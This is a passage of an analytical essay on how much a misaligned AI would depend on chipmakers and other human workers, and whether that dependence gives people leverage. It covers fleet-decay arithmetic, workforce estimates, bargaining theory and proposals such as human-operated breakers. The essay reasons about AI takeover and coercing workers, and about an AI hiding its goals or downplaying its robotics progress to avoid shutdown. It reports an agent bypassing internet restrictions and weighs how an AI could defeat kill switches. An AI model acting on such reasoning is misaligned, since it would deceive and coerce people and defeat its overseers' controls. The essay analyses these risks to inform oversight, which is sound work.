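Now suppose that better software triples the amount of work each chip can do every year. After three years each surviving chip does 3³, or 27, times as much as before. The fleet as a whole does 0.4 × 27, or about 11 times its original work. In general, the amount of work after *t* years is (1 − *t*/5) × *g*^*t*, where *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency and the original amount is 1:

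| Years without new chips | Chips still working | Work with no efficiency gain | Work with a gain of 1.5 times a year | Work with a gain of 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6 | 1.35 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.4 | 1.35 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An efficiency gain of only 36% a year would let the fleet do as much work after three years as at the start. But efficiency gains don't help once the last chip has failed, so an AI that looked at its total output might see little sign of trouble until its fifth year.

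The assumption of evenly spread ages is pessimistic, because companies have been buying more accelerators each year. If the fleet had been doubling every year, about 77% of its chips would be less than two years old when replacements stopped, so that share would still be working three years later. In practice, some chips would fail before they were five years old, and a few might last ten years.

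The assumption that efficiency would triple each year is more doubtful. It resembles Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard was halving about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. But the efficiency of running models need not improve as fast as the efficiency of training them. Researchers also made those gains while their computing power was growing rapidly, whereas an AI with a shrinking fleet of chips would have to take some away from other work to run experiments. Some software improvements rely on features of new chips, such as arithmetic with fewer digits, and would stop if no new chips arrived. The easiest improvements also tend to come first. An AI that could do its own research might overcome some of these problems, but it couldn't count on a gain of 27 times in three years.

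### Whether survival or growth comes first

If people stopped making chips, an AI would first lose the ability to add hardware. Wafers would sit half-finished in the fabs, and no new accelerators would arrive once existing stocks ran out. The AI's current chips could keep working for years.

The need for chipmakers therefore limits an AI's growth well before it threatens the AI's survival. This matters most for an AI in a hurry, perhaps because it has a rival whose fabs are still running. An AI that had lost its chipmakers would fall further behind such a rival every month. Even with experienced people, it takes more than a year from the delivery of a lithography machine until chips from a new production line go on sale, according to heise online.

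An AI with a secure power supply would have until its chips wore out to relearn chipmaking. Five years might be enough if it had already learned most of the work from former workers, but probably not if Lee is right that decades are needed. The fabs would also deteriorate as photoresist expired, pumps seized up and dust settled in the clean rooms, so the AI would have to start before it was down to its last few failing chips.

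## How many workers AI systems would need

An AI that kept the chipmakers alive and working would not have to relearn their trade, but it would also need many other workers, from turbine mechanics to miners. A small workforce would be much easier to keep alive and working than a large one, so the minimum number of workers an AI needs could become dangerously low well before it reaches zero.

In her debate with Lee, Cotra says it matters a great deal whether AI systems need a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. She argues that if they need only thousands or hundreds, an AI might get by with a small group of people it had coerced or who had willingly sided with it.

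The median wage in the American energy sector is $58,810 a year (Burleigh 2026, *Goldman Sachs says America’s energy sector will need 500,000 more workers*). At that rate, 20 million workers would cost about $1.2 trillion a year, which is more than any company's yearly revenue. A thousand workers would cost about $59 million a year, or roughly 0.2% of what Epoch thinks the Abilene campus cost.

Coercion also gets harder as the number of workers grows. If one guard could watch ten workers, 20 million workers would require two million guards, and the AI would have to keep the guards loyal too. A thousand workers would require only a hundred, and the AI might be able to keep the operation secret.

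These costs would matter less to an AI that secretly controlled the companies and governments already employing the workers. Needing a large workforce is a bigger obstacle for an AI that has revealed its intentions or wrecked the economy. That need would also protect few people, since 20 million workers are only 0.25% of the world's population.

### How many people do the work today

Lee agrees with Cotra's guess that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, but neither has counted them. Cotra wants to know how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. Counting everyone who works in the relevant industries would not answer this, since many of them are expanding the infrastructure.

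Data centers themselves employ few people once they are running. Estimates for Abilene range from more than 100 permanent jobs to more than a thousand. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, projects in its highest scenario that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2030. If every gigawatt needs 1,000 staff, data centers using that much power would need only 50,000 people to run them.

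Building data centers takes far more labor than running them. *Data Centers, AI, and the Urgent Need for Skilled Trades*, an article about a McKinsey report, says a typical data center employs up to 1,500 people during construction, and the largest campuses employ several times as many. CSIS assumes that each megawatt takes five person-years of work to build the data center, six to build the power plants and 0.05 to build transmission lines. For 50 gigawatts, that comes to about 550,000 person-years, or 110,000 people working for five years.

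Power workers are harder to count because AI shares the grid with everyone else. Burleigh reports that the American energy sector employed about 8.5 million people in 2024, although the official count includes carmaking. If data centers used 4% of the country's electricity, we might attribute 4% of these workers to them, or 340,000. But a data center needs the whole length of the power line that feeds it, even if others use it too. Counting everyone in the sector would make the figure 25 times as high. The same problem arises with mines, ports and chemical plants, which is one reason to treat "tens of millions" as a guess.

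### What the labor shortages measure

Goldman Sachs' *Power industry may need more workers by 2030* estimates that the United States will have to fill about 510,000 new jobs in the power industry and the European Union about 250,000. About 207,000 of the American jobs are in transmission and distribution, and the rest are in manufacturing, building and operating power equipment.

News reports have sometimes made these numbers sound more relevant to AI than they are. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Ford CEO Jim Farley says America is sleepwalking past its ‘essential economy’*, describes the 500,000 American jobs as the number required "just to build and power data centers". But Goldman Sachs' estimate covers all growth in electricity demand, which the bank expects to be 2.5% a year, with data centers contributing one percentage point. If jobs were divided in the same proportion, data centers would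 account for about 200,000 of them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can’t be vibe-coded away*, gives a figure of 760,000 workers in an article about American shortages, but this appears to be the sum of the American and European estimates.

CSIS looks only at the AI buildout and gets smaller numbers. It estimates how many skilled tradespeople the United States will need by 2030 beyond those it already expects to have:

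| CSIS scenario | Historical comparison | Extra skilled workers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Dot-com boom and bust | About 63,000 |
| Middle | Spread of the personal computer | More than 100,000 |
| High | Electrification and mass industry | About 140,000 |

None of these figures measures the minimum human workforce. An AI that stopped expanding could do without most construction work, and some of the electricians wiring new data centers could maintain the old ones instead. So even if there were too few workers to build new data centers, there might be plenty to keep the existing ones running.

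The shortages are better evidence of how slowly skilled workers can be replaced. CSIS says that electricians and pipefitters usually spend four or five years as apprentices, and that a lack of instructors may be the main limit on training more, because experienced electricians can earn much more working in the field than teaching. Goldman Sachs counts 45,000 people in energy apprenticeships in 2024, when the country needed about 65,000 a year. If an AI lost its electricians, it could not quickly train others in the usual way, even if millions of people were willing to learn.

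Some ways of making AI less dependent on people take a lot of labor to set up. Goldman Sachs says that renewable power requires more than 2.5 times as much labor as fossil fuels, counting everything from making the equipment to maintaining it. An AI that switched to solar power to avoid relying on fuel deliveries might therefore need more workers at first, even if it needed fewer later.

### How much of the work needs a body

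Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate of which tasks would still require physical work if AI could do every remote job. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he investigates how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work. He starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The US government's 2017 tables cover 402 industries and show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining it takes to produce aluminum.

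Binder replaces human labor in these tables with chips and robots, and calculates which industries the economy would need if it put everything into its own expansion. Restaurants and law firms nearly disappear, leaving mostly construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry. This mix is closer to what AI needs than today's economy is, but an economy expanding as fast as it can would employ more builders than one that only kept existing AI systems running.

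He then uses O*NET, the American government's database of occupations, to divide each remaining job into activities. He weights each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorts the activities by what it would take to automate them:

| What the task requires | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| No body, because a remote worker could do it or nobody would need it done | About 53% |
| Operating a machine, such as a crane or truck | 6% |
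| Looking at something, measuring it or reading an instrument | 8% |
| Moving around and using hands | 33% |

The first group is mostly routine paperwork, data collection and coordination. In principle, an AI could also take over machine operation and perception, but somebody would first have to fit the machines with controls and sensors. Until then, 47% of the tasks would need people on site.

About half of the hands-on work takes place in factories, 32% is outdoor work such as construction, and 18% is maintenance and repair. Repairs make up only about 6% of all labor, but if human work stopped, the lack of repairs would affect existing AI systems first. Repairs are also among the hardest tasks to automate because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places.

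*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* assumes American production methods, which probably makes the hands-on share too low for AI's supply chain. Much of that supply chain is in countries where wages are lower and companies have less reason to replace people with machines. The share is also weighted by how many people perform each activity, not by how long they spend on it. If hands-on tasks take longer than paperwork, they could make up well over 33% of working hours.

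Gao and Huang (2026) partially test this division between physical and cognitive work. They break 1,961 O*NET activities into 15,817 smaller actions and score different kinds of work from 0 to 1 on their exposure to automation. Physical work with tools averages 0.054, while planning and design averages 0.499. Language models did much of the classification and 31 experts helped calibrate it, so the scores are less precise than three decimal places suggest. But the ninefold gap is large enough to support the view that AI will leave people with mostly physical work.

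### From millions to thousands

Suppose that today's AI systems need 20 million workers and that 33% of their work is hands-on. If AI did everything else, 6.6 million workers would still be needed. If robots then did 95% of the hands-on work, that number would fall to 330,000, and if they did 99%, it would fall to 66,000. The 20 million figure is one reading of "tens of millions", but the result depends more on how much robots can do. Doubling the starting figure doubles the result, while raising the robots' share from 95% to 99% cuts it by four-fifths.

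The same arithmetic shows how capable robots would have to be to reach each of Cotra's thresholds:

| People still needed | Share of hands-on work that robots must do |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 85% |
| 100,000 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.85% |
| 1,000 | 99.985% |

Robots that still failed at many tasks could reduce the number of people an AI needs from 6.6 million to a million. To reduce it to a thousand, robots would have to do all but about one part in 6,600 of the work. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough, but she imagines them working alongside millions of robots, much as a few people in a highly automated factory still pick things up and put them down.

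Lee doubts that AI would ever depend on only a thousand people, because it could replace them with robots, even ones that broke down once a week, and keep repairing or replacing the robots. This is a good reason to think that such a stage would be short. It could still be harmful, because a misaligned AI might take control during it or before it.

It might also be hard to tell from the number of jobs when AI had reached one of these thresholds. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers than it has today. Companies might expand in this way rather than cut staff, so employment in AI's supply chain could stay at 20 million while the number of people needed to sustain today's AI population fell to one million.

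### Work spread across the world

Lee's main objection to small estimates is that workers have to be where the work is. Even if a robot did 99% of a job, somebody would have to be on site for the rest. The calculation so far doesn't account for this. Lee doesn't know whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of workers, but he is confident that it would be far more than thousands.

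Suppose the remaining tasks arise at 100,000 mines, substations, pipelines and factories, and each site needs one person on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The AI would need at least 420,000 people, even if most spent their shifts waiting for something to break. That is more than six times the 66,000 people in the earlier example.

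If each site could wait a day for help, one team could travel between ten of them, and the AI would need only about 42,000 people. The number depends heavily on how urgent the repairs are, and spare equipment would make it possible to wait. An AI could also reduce the number of sites by running one large mine instead of several small ones, or by building its power plants next to its data centers. But it can't choose where the quartz and copper are, and a more concentrated supply chain would be more exposed to a single accident.

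The need for specialist skills raises the number again, because the workers near a broken machine may not have the skills to repair it. If every site needed access to an electrician, a welder and a mechanic, the AI would need up to three times as many people, unless some could do more than one job. The problem is worse in chip fabs, where engineers may specialize in one part of one machine.

Employers already have trouble getting skilled workers to where they are needed. Lichtenberg reports that when several large data center projects start in one region, they exhaust the local supply of workers within months. In Northern Virginia, Microsoft has employed electricians who commute from 75 miles away. A site can fail to attract enough electricians even though the United States as a whole has plenty.

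The workers would also need people to grow their food, treat their illnesses and maintain their homes, unless AI systems and robots could do that too. If every two workers needed one person to support them, the total would rise from 330,000 to 495,000. If the dependence lasted for decades, new workers would have to be trained to replace those who left. A trade that takes four years to learn and that people practice for 30 years would need about 13 apprentices for every 100 qualified workers.

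### AI-directed human labor

An AI could reduce its need for skilled workers by telling less skilled workers what to do. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, imagine workers carrying phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch them and advise them in real time. The AI would also use what it saw to redesign production, and it could coordinate thousands of people on a complicated project by adjusting the plan as they worked. None of this requires better robots, so they expect it to come before fully automated factories.

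In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, they estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* adds that this could happen within a few years. They multiply three gains:

- Workers become about twice as productive. Studies suggest that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and AI advice might bring everyone close to that level or beyond it.
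- Organizations become about three times as productive, because AI could run them as well as the best firms.
- The number of manual workers doubles as people whose desk jobs have been automated take up physical work.

Together, these gains make a factor of 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. However, the third gain comes from adding people, so it doesn't reduce the minimum human workforce. The first two would let an AI get the same output from about one-sixth as many people. In the example above, the number of hands-on workers would fall from 6.6 million to 1.1 million before robots replaced any of them.

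Even a sixfold gain may be too optimistic, because the best firms often have better equipment and workers as well as better management. AI advice can't supply the equipment, and multiplying the first two gains may count the better workers twice. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for the equipment by comparing average firms with very good ones rather than the most exceptional. One reader objected that the estimate for workers could instead be too low, because it assumes that their productivity follows a bell curve. If the best workers are many times better than the average, AI direction could achieve more.

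The effect on skills could matter more than the effect on output. If instructions through an earpiece could replace most of a four-year apprenticeship, an AI that lost its electricians could recruit almost anyone able to do manual work. Threats or high wages would then need to sway only some of the people nearby.

Google's system for prescribing data center repairs is a limited example of AI directing workers. But those workers are trained technicians, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI could guide a novice through a repair.

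Older evidence from machining is less encouraging. Karvonen (2025), in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, found that the leading models of the time could not plan basic manufacturing work. He blames a lack of data, since machinists rarely write down all the small considerations in setting up a part because it is quicker to teach someone in person. AI models have improved a great deal since April 2025, so they may no longer fail at these tasks. The lack of data may last longer, although cameras worn by workers would help fill the gap.

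Karvonen tested whether models could plan the work, but not whether untrained people could carry it out with an AI guiding them. A fuller test would give such people a camera and an earpiece so the AI could direct them through repairs that normally require a qualified technician, and record how many they completed, how long they took and what they broke. They would probably do best at jobs like swapping a server module, where the parts are standard and the AI can see everything it needs to. Welding would go worse, because even a novice who knows exactly what to do needs practice. Live electrical work would be the most dangerous, since a novice who misunderstood one instruction could be killed.

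## Whether dependence gives people bargaining power

An AI that can coach almost anyone through an electrical repair has little reason to make concessions to the electricians it already has. For people to bargain successfully with a misaligned AI, being needed is not enough:

- they have to notice that its interests conflict with theirs;
- enough of them have to be able to stop work together;
- they have to be able to bear the cost of stopping for longer than the AI can;
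- the AI has to be unable to replace them easily.

If any one of these conditions fails, an AI can depend heavily on people without conceding anything to them. In AI 2027, people are rich and trust their AI advisers, so hardly anyone sees a reason to strike.

A strike may be harder to endure than it sounds. If everyone who works on the grid walked out, data centers would probably lose power within days or weeks, but so would hospitals, water pumps and the strikers' own homes. If technicians instead refused to service data centers but kept doing their other work, the public would suffer much less. But a data center that still had power might run for months before it broke down, and the strikers would have to go without pay in the meantime.

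A thousand technicians would be easier for an AI to bribe or guard than 20 million workers, but they could also agree on a plan more easily.

### Dividing 100 units

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to the problem of how two parties should split the gains from an agreement. In its simplest form, each side gets its outside option, and the two divide whatever is left equally. Suppose people and an AI can produce 100 units of value by working together, and people would have 40 without an agreement. If the AI's outside option is *a*, people get 40 + (100 − 40 − *a*)/2, which simplifies to 70 − *a*/2:

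| AI's outside option | Left to divide | People get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| 50 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

At 60, people gain nothing from the agreement. Above 60, the AI does better without them.

Robots could have this effect even if they were less capable than people. An AI with an outside option of 50 does only half as well alone as it does with people, but people's gain from the agreement has already fallen from 30 units to 5. People could therefore lose most of their bargaining power while AI companies were still hiring technicians.

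People's outside option matters just as much, and it is likely to get worse as they come to depend on AI. If hospitals, banks and power grids relied on AI, switching it off might leave people with 10 units rather than 40. They would then get 55 units instead of 70 from an AI with no outside option, and 30 instead of 45 from an AI with an outside option of 50. In the second case, the agreement would leave them 20 units better off than no agreement, up from 5, so they might feel that AI was doing more for them even as their share shrank.

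Nash's solution treats the two sides as equally good at bargaining, so an AI that could wait longer or bluff better might get more than half the gains. The example also assumes that the AI would let people keep their 40 units if the two sides failed to agree.

### Whether an AI would trade or use force

People who doubt that an AI would bother to bargain with us sometimes point out that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of AI Impacts, thinks they misunderstand why we don't. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and chasing away pests. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, and Grace guesses that about $5 worth would be enough to hire it. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she thinks a colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor each day. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

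Grace argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier. An AI could talk to us, so an inability to communicate would not prevent trade.

But the ability to communicate makes coercion possible as well as trade. Grace observes that we can kill ants but can't force them to do most of the jobs she lists. People understand threats, so an AI could force them to work. Her argument gives an AI a reason to use human labor, but it doesn't show that the AI would pay a fair price for it.

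The theory of comparative advantage has a similar gap. Under the theory, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A reply in *Comparative advantage and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that the theory compares trading only with being left alone, so the stronger party could do better still by killing the other and taking its property. Another commenter claims that European colonists and Native Americans hardly traded. A third rightly calls this "wildly mistaken", since the fur trade lasted for centuries. But colonists still took most of the land, so a long history of profitable trade did not protect the weaker side.

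Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. She doubts that this will happen at the same time as they become very powerful, and thinks people might remain useful in a range of niches for a while. If so, the people in those niches would have something to sell, but everyone else would have to rely on them to bargain on their behalf.

### Why today's terms might not last

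Even an AI that preferred trade to force would have trouble convincing people that it would keep its side of a bargain once it had robots. The political scientist James Fearon analyzed the same problem between states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War harms both sides, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength and a motive to lie about it, or they may be unable to commit to the settlement.

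In his model of the commitment problem, two states divide something valuable in every period, and one of them is about to grow stronger. Once it has done so, it will demand a larger share, and the other will have to accept. No court or police force can hold the stronger state to its earlier promise. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight at once, while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon shows that it will do so if

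δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *p*₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, *p*₂ is its chance later, *c* is what the war would cost the declining state, and δ is how much each side values the next period compared with this one.

In the case of AI, people are the declining side. Suppose people and an AI divide 100 units every year, and both value each year at 90% of the one before, so all the years together are worth 1,000 units. This year, while the AI still needs human labor, people have an 80% chance of winning a conflict with it. Next year, when it has robots, their chance will be 10%. A conflict in either year would reduce people's total by 50 units.

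Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 1,000 − 50, or 750 units, to people. Fighting next year would be worth only 0.1 × 1,000 − 50, or 50 units, so the AI could then avoid a fight by giving them five units a year. Even if it gave them all 100 units this year, waiting would be worth only 100 + 0.9 × 50, or 145 units. Both sides would do better under a permanent split of 77 to 23 than in a conflict. People would get 770 units and the AI would get 230, while it could expect at most 200 from fighting. But nobody could make the AI keep to those terms after its robots arrived.

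This can happen even if neither side misunderstands the other. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it dreads the peace it will have to accept, not because it expects the other side to attack later. People in this position would have a strong reason to shut down a misaligned AI while it still needed them, and an AI that foresaw this would have a strong reason to hide its goals and downplay its progress in robotics. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, another LessWrong post, applies the same reasoning to countries and argues that they face a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence.

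Fearon suggests that the rising side can partly solve this problem by giving up or limiting the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive to attack them. An AI might similarly leave robot factories or power stations under human control. The arrangement would have to be difficult to undo, because an AI that could take them over at any time would have given up very little.

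Concessions by people raise the opposite problem, since some would make the AI stronger in later negotiations. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defense of Leningrad, partly because the Finns believed he would use them to press for more. People might refuse to let an AI have its own power plant for the same reason, even if it offered a good price. Powell (2006) argues that Fearon's separate examples of commitment problems share one mechanism, a shift in power. For AI, that shift could come from anything that reduced its need for people, including software that made unskilled workers useful.

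Ordinary wages are less of a problem. If an AI paid technicians every week, a side that was cheated would lose at most a week's work or pay. Small installments work well as long as both sides expect to continue, but they can't protect people against a betrayal that leaves them permanently powerless.

### Deals with a misaligned AI

Some researchers want to prepare for such bargaining. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partially misaligned AIs, describes an AI that wants to take over the world but thinks it has only a 20% chance of succeeding. At present, its best option may be to hide its aims and try anyway. If it could negotiate safely, it might offer to give up the attempt in exchange for 20% of what is at stake and a promise from its developers not to delete it. If the developers then revealed defenses that cut its chance to 5%, its share would fall.

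These percentages leave out the damage from a conflict, which makes a deal attractive to both sides. Suppose a fight would destroy 30 of the 100 units at stake. An AI with a 20% chance of winning could expect 0.2 × 70, or 14 units, and people could expect 56. If they avoid the fight and split the 30 units saved equally, the AI gets 29 and people get 71. If better defenses cut the AI's chance to 5%, it would get 18.5 and people 81.5. *Agenda* reaches the same general conclusion, that stronger security reduces what people have to offer in a deal as well as the likelihood of takeover.

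The calculation also shows why threats are such a problem. If the AI could arrange for a fight to destroy 60 units instead of 30, its share would rise from 29 to 38, even at its original odds of winning. *Agenda* acknowledges that any system for making deals has to reward honest negotiation without rewarding manufactured threats, and leaves this problem unsolved.

An AI that admitted it was misaligned would give its developers a reason to shut it down. *Agenda* proposes a "negotiation box" in which a trusted delegate for each side would bargain in secret. The delegates would publish only the result, and their memories would then be wiped. Developers could build trust by keeping small promises over a long period, or by placing resources with an independent organization that would look after the AI's interests. However, keeping small promises is weak evidence of how either side would behave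 when everything was at stake. *Agenda* also notes that humanity is not a single agent, so a company that promised an AI a share of the world's resources could not be sure of delivering it.

Human labor could make some of these deals easier to enforce. An AI that relied on technicians would have something to lose if it broke a deal, and people could offer it maintenance and spare parts instead of promising rewards far in the future. This only works while the AI needs the technicians, so it is most useful for short agreements, such as rewarding an AI for revealing what it knows about other misaligned systems.

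### Workers, companies and governments

The examples so far treat people as one party, but the people who maintain AI systems, the companies that own them and the governments that regulate them would often disagree about what to demand.

Companies currently have the most direct control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused part of its training for two weeks that summer and held back its largest planned run until August 28. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). These pauses show that a company can notice a problem and act on it even when doing so delays its own work. They are poor evidence about workers' power, because OpenAI's managers made the decisions and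 no technician had to refuse to work. The company could also have paused training if robots had been running its data centers, as long as the robots obeyed it.

Governments can restrict what companies connect and build. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centers. Such a pause limits how fast AI can grow, but sites that already have power can keep running. Companies may also respond by generating more of their own electricity, as Crusoe did at Abilene.

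Workers can stop existing systems as well as new ones, but only if they act together, and their employers and governments may try to prevent that. *Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) recounts that during the First World War, the American and British governments put coalfields and railways under their own administrators and excused some of the workers from military service, which reduced strikes. A government that considered AI vital to its security might treat data center technicians the same way. If a misaligned AI were advising that government, the workers' importance would become a reason to restrict them.

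### What coal miners could shut down

Mitchell offers the most encouraging precedent for people who hope technicians could restrain AI. Before coal, most energy came from woods, pastures and rivers scattered across the countryside, and no group of workers could cut it off. Coal came from a few regions and reached factories and cities along narrow routes of railways, canals and docks. Workers at the main junctions could interrupt a whole country's energy supply, and Mitchell argues that this power helped them win democratic rights. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in a major industry.

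Sometimes these strikes changed national policy. After two waves of strikes in Germany's coalfields in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II abandoned Bismarck's hard line on labor and supported reforms. In March 1890 he opened an international conference on labor standards in Berlin. The same day, miners in England and Wales began a strike of about 260,000 people that threatened to leave the factories of northern England without fuel.

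AI's supply chain also depends on workers whom chipmakers could not easily replace, such as ASML's support staff. But AI systems could keep running on their existing chips for years after the fabs stopped, whereas factories without coal soon had to close. A strike by power station staff would work faster, but it would also cut off everyone else's electricity.

Miners also had unusual freedom at work. They often worked in pairs in underground chambers, out of sight of any manager, and decided where to cut and how much rock to leave standing. Mitchell attributes their militancy partly to wanting to defend this independence. Workers taking directions from an AI through a camera and an earpiece would have almost no such independence. The AI would see what they did and hear them discuss a strike, and it could change their shifts or instructions before they were ready to act.

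Even the miners often lost. They formed an alliance with Britain's dockers and railway workers that could in theory have shut down the country, but in April 1921 the other unions called off their planned sympathy strike. In 1926 a general strike on the miners' behalf collapsed after nine days. The miners held out for months until poverty drove them back to work, mostly for longer hours and lower pay. The country needed them as much in 1926 as it had before, but the government had prepared for the strike and could outlast them.

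The rise of oil weakened the miners further. Morris (2017), in *How coal and oil impact democracy differently*, summarizes Mitchell's later book as arguing that oil replaced coal partly as "a way of keeping democratic demands in check". Columbia News quotes Mitchell as saying that coal helped create the possibility of modern democracy and oil helped create its limits. Oil takes fewer workers to produce than coal, and a tanker can sail to another port if dockers strike. Computing is even easier to move. If technicians at one data center went on strike, an AI could transfer its work to another in seconds, so they would have to close many sites at once to stop it.

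### Rulers who stop needing their subjects

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance, believed that every government is vulnerable to people refusing to cooperate. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, he argues that rulers have no power of their own and depend on the cooperation of the population and its institutions. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a review essay, lists the sources of power he thought rulers drew from their subjects: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors, material resources, and sanctions (the ability to punish).

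An AI would need people to supply fewer of Sharp's sources of power than a human dictator does, because it would have much of the skill and knowledge itself. Before it had robots, it would still need people to do physical work and to punish those who disobeyed, and if it ruled through a president, it would need that person's authority. Sharp's theory therefore gives the most hope in the early period, when police officers and soldiers could refuse to carry out an AI's orders, and much less once machines can do their jobs. A self-sufficient AI would be in a similar position to a conqueror who wants land without the people on it and so does not need their cooperation.

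Rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing what their people produce, show how governments behave when they need their citizens less. Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Governments have historically needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and he argues that this gave citizens bargaining power. If robots produced the wealth and fought the wars, citizens would lose that power, much as horses lost their place on farms and in armies once engines could replace them.

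A state that doesn't need its people can still treat them well, out of habit, principle or fear of unrest. Norway has grown rich on oil and remains a democracy, and several Gulf monarchies provide generous benefits to citizens who have little say in government. But Norway had stable democratic institutions long before it found oil in 1969. If its example applies to AI, people would do better to secure their rights while their labor still matters than to demand them afterwards.

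Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this argument from governments to the economy and culture. They think these systems serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people to function. Wages have made up around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did the work, less money would go to workers, companies would have less reason to make what people wanted, and unions would lose their bargaining power because employers could use AI instead.

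People could lose bargaining power without any AI plotting against them. Kulveit and colleagues describe companies and governments that each hand more decisions to AI because their competitors are doing so. In a milder version, people remain wealthy but lose influence over the economy. In the worst version, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford to live. Governments could redistribute the income from AI, but people would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

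Kulveit and colleagues also reproduce a simplified economic model in which machines take over the remaining human tasks one by one. Wages rise at first, because the tasks that only people can do become more valuable, and then collapse before the last task is automated. If the model is right, high pay for electricians and fab technicians is weak evidence that their bargaining power will last, since that power may be highest shortly before it disappears.

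*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The need for physical labor could interrupt it. However, a shortage of technicians would mainly increase the technicians' own bargaining power. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would have to keep these technicians satisfied, as oil states have to satisfy their armies and the people who run their oil fields. It could still ignore most voters.

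### Keeping people necessary

If dependence gives people some power, they could try to preserve it. Two of Lee's readers suggested banning dexterous robots or requiring a human operator for every group of repair robots. The operator rule would save jobs but provide little leverage, because the robots could still make repairs after the operator walked out. To keep people necessary, a law would have to limit what robots can do and be enforced before companies built millions of capable ones.

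Binder doubts that any such limit could last, because he thinks "someone would say yes" to the robots. If one American state banned them, factories would move to the next. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base, which is also the basis of military power. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation to cheat would remain.

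This is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a temporary ban. A country that wanted to defect would need large numbers of accelerators, and only a handful of countries have companies that can make them or the tools to produce them. If those countries were part of the agreement, they could refuse to sell. The defector would then have to build its own chip industry, which might take many years without help from experienced people. It would have a strong incentive to try, and AI could speed up the work.

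A narrower limit would also be less tempting to break. Binder estimates that production could grow 20-fold while people still did one task in 20, which suggests that a country could reserve a few essential jobs for people without giving up much growth at first. These would have to be jobs that everything else relied on, such as restarting power stations or replacing parts in lithography machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to try harder to get around a restriction the more value it sacrifices, which favors rules that sacrifice little over sweeping ones. They think limits on AI's influence will mostly serve as stopgaps, and that even these will depend on international coordination.

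Electricity may be a more practical means of control, because a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide and usually needs official permission to connect to the grid. Governments already attach conditions to these connections for other reasons. Ireland requires new data centers to provide generating capacity, and Singapore makes companies compete for a limited allowance. Regulators could also require operators of the largest AI sites to disclose what they run and to install a switch that lets the authorities cut power to the site.

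The switch gives people leverage only if an AI cannot override it. An AI might be able to hack a remotely operated switch, but without robots it would find it much harder to defeat a breaker that only a person on site can close. Engineers could also design the breaker to open automatically unless staff reset it every few days. The staff could then cut off the power by not coming to work, and an AI that killed them or drove them away would shut itself down.

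The authorities would also have to be willing to cut the power. If the same data center served hospitals, banks and emergency services, a shutdown could do more immediate harm to people than to the AI, which might have copies elsewhere. Governments could require companies to keep essential services on separate machines, or to maintain backups that work without AI. Either measure would leave people better off if they had to do without the AI, and would make the threat of a shutdown more credible.

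Private power supplies are the main weakness of this approach. A rule that applied only to grid connections would encourage companies to build their own gas plants or solar farms, and it would not cover satellites. Regulators would have to cover private plants too, preferably before companies built them, since adding a human-operated breaker to a new site is much easier than forcing one on an AI that already has its own electricity.

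## Whether robots can do the physical work

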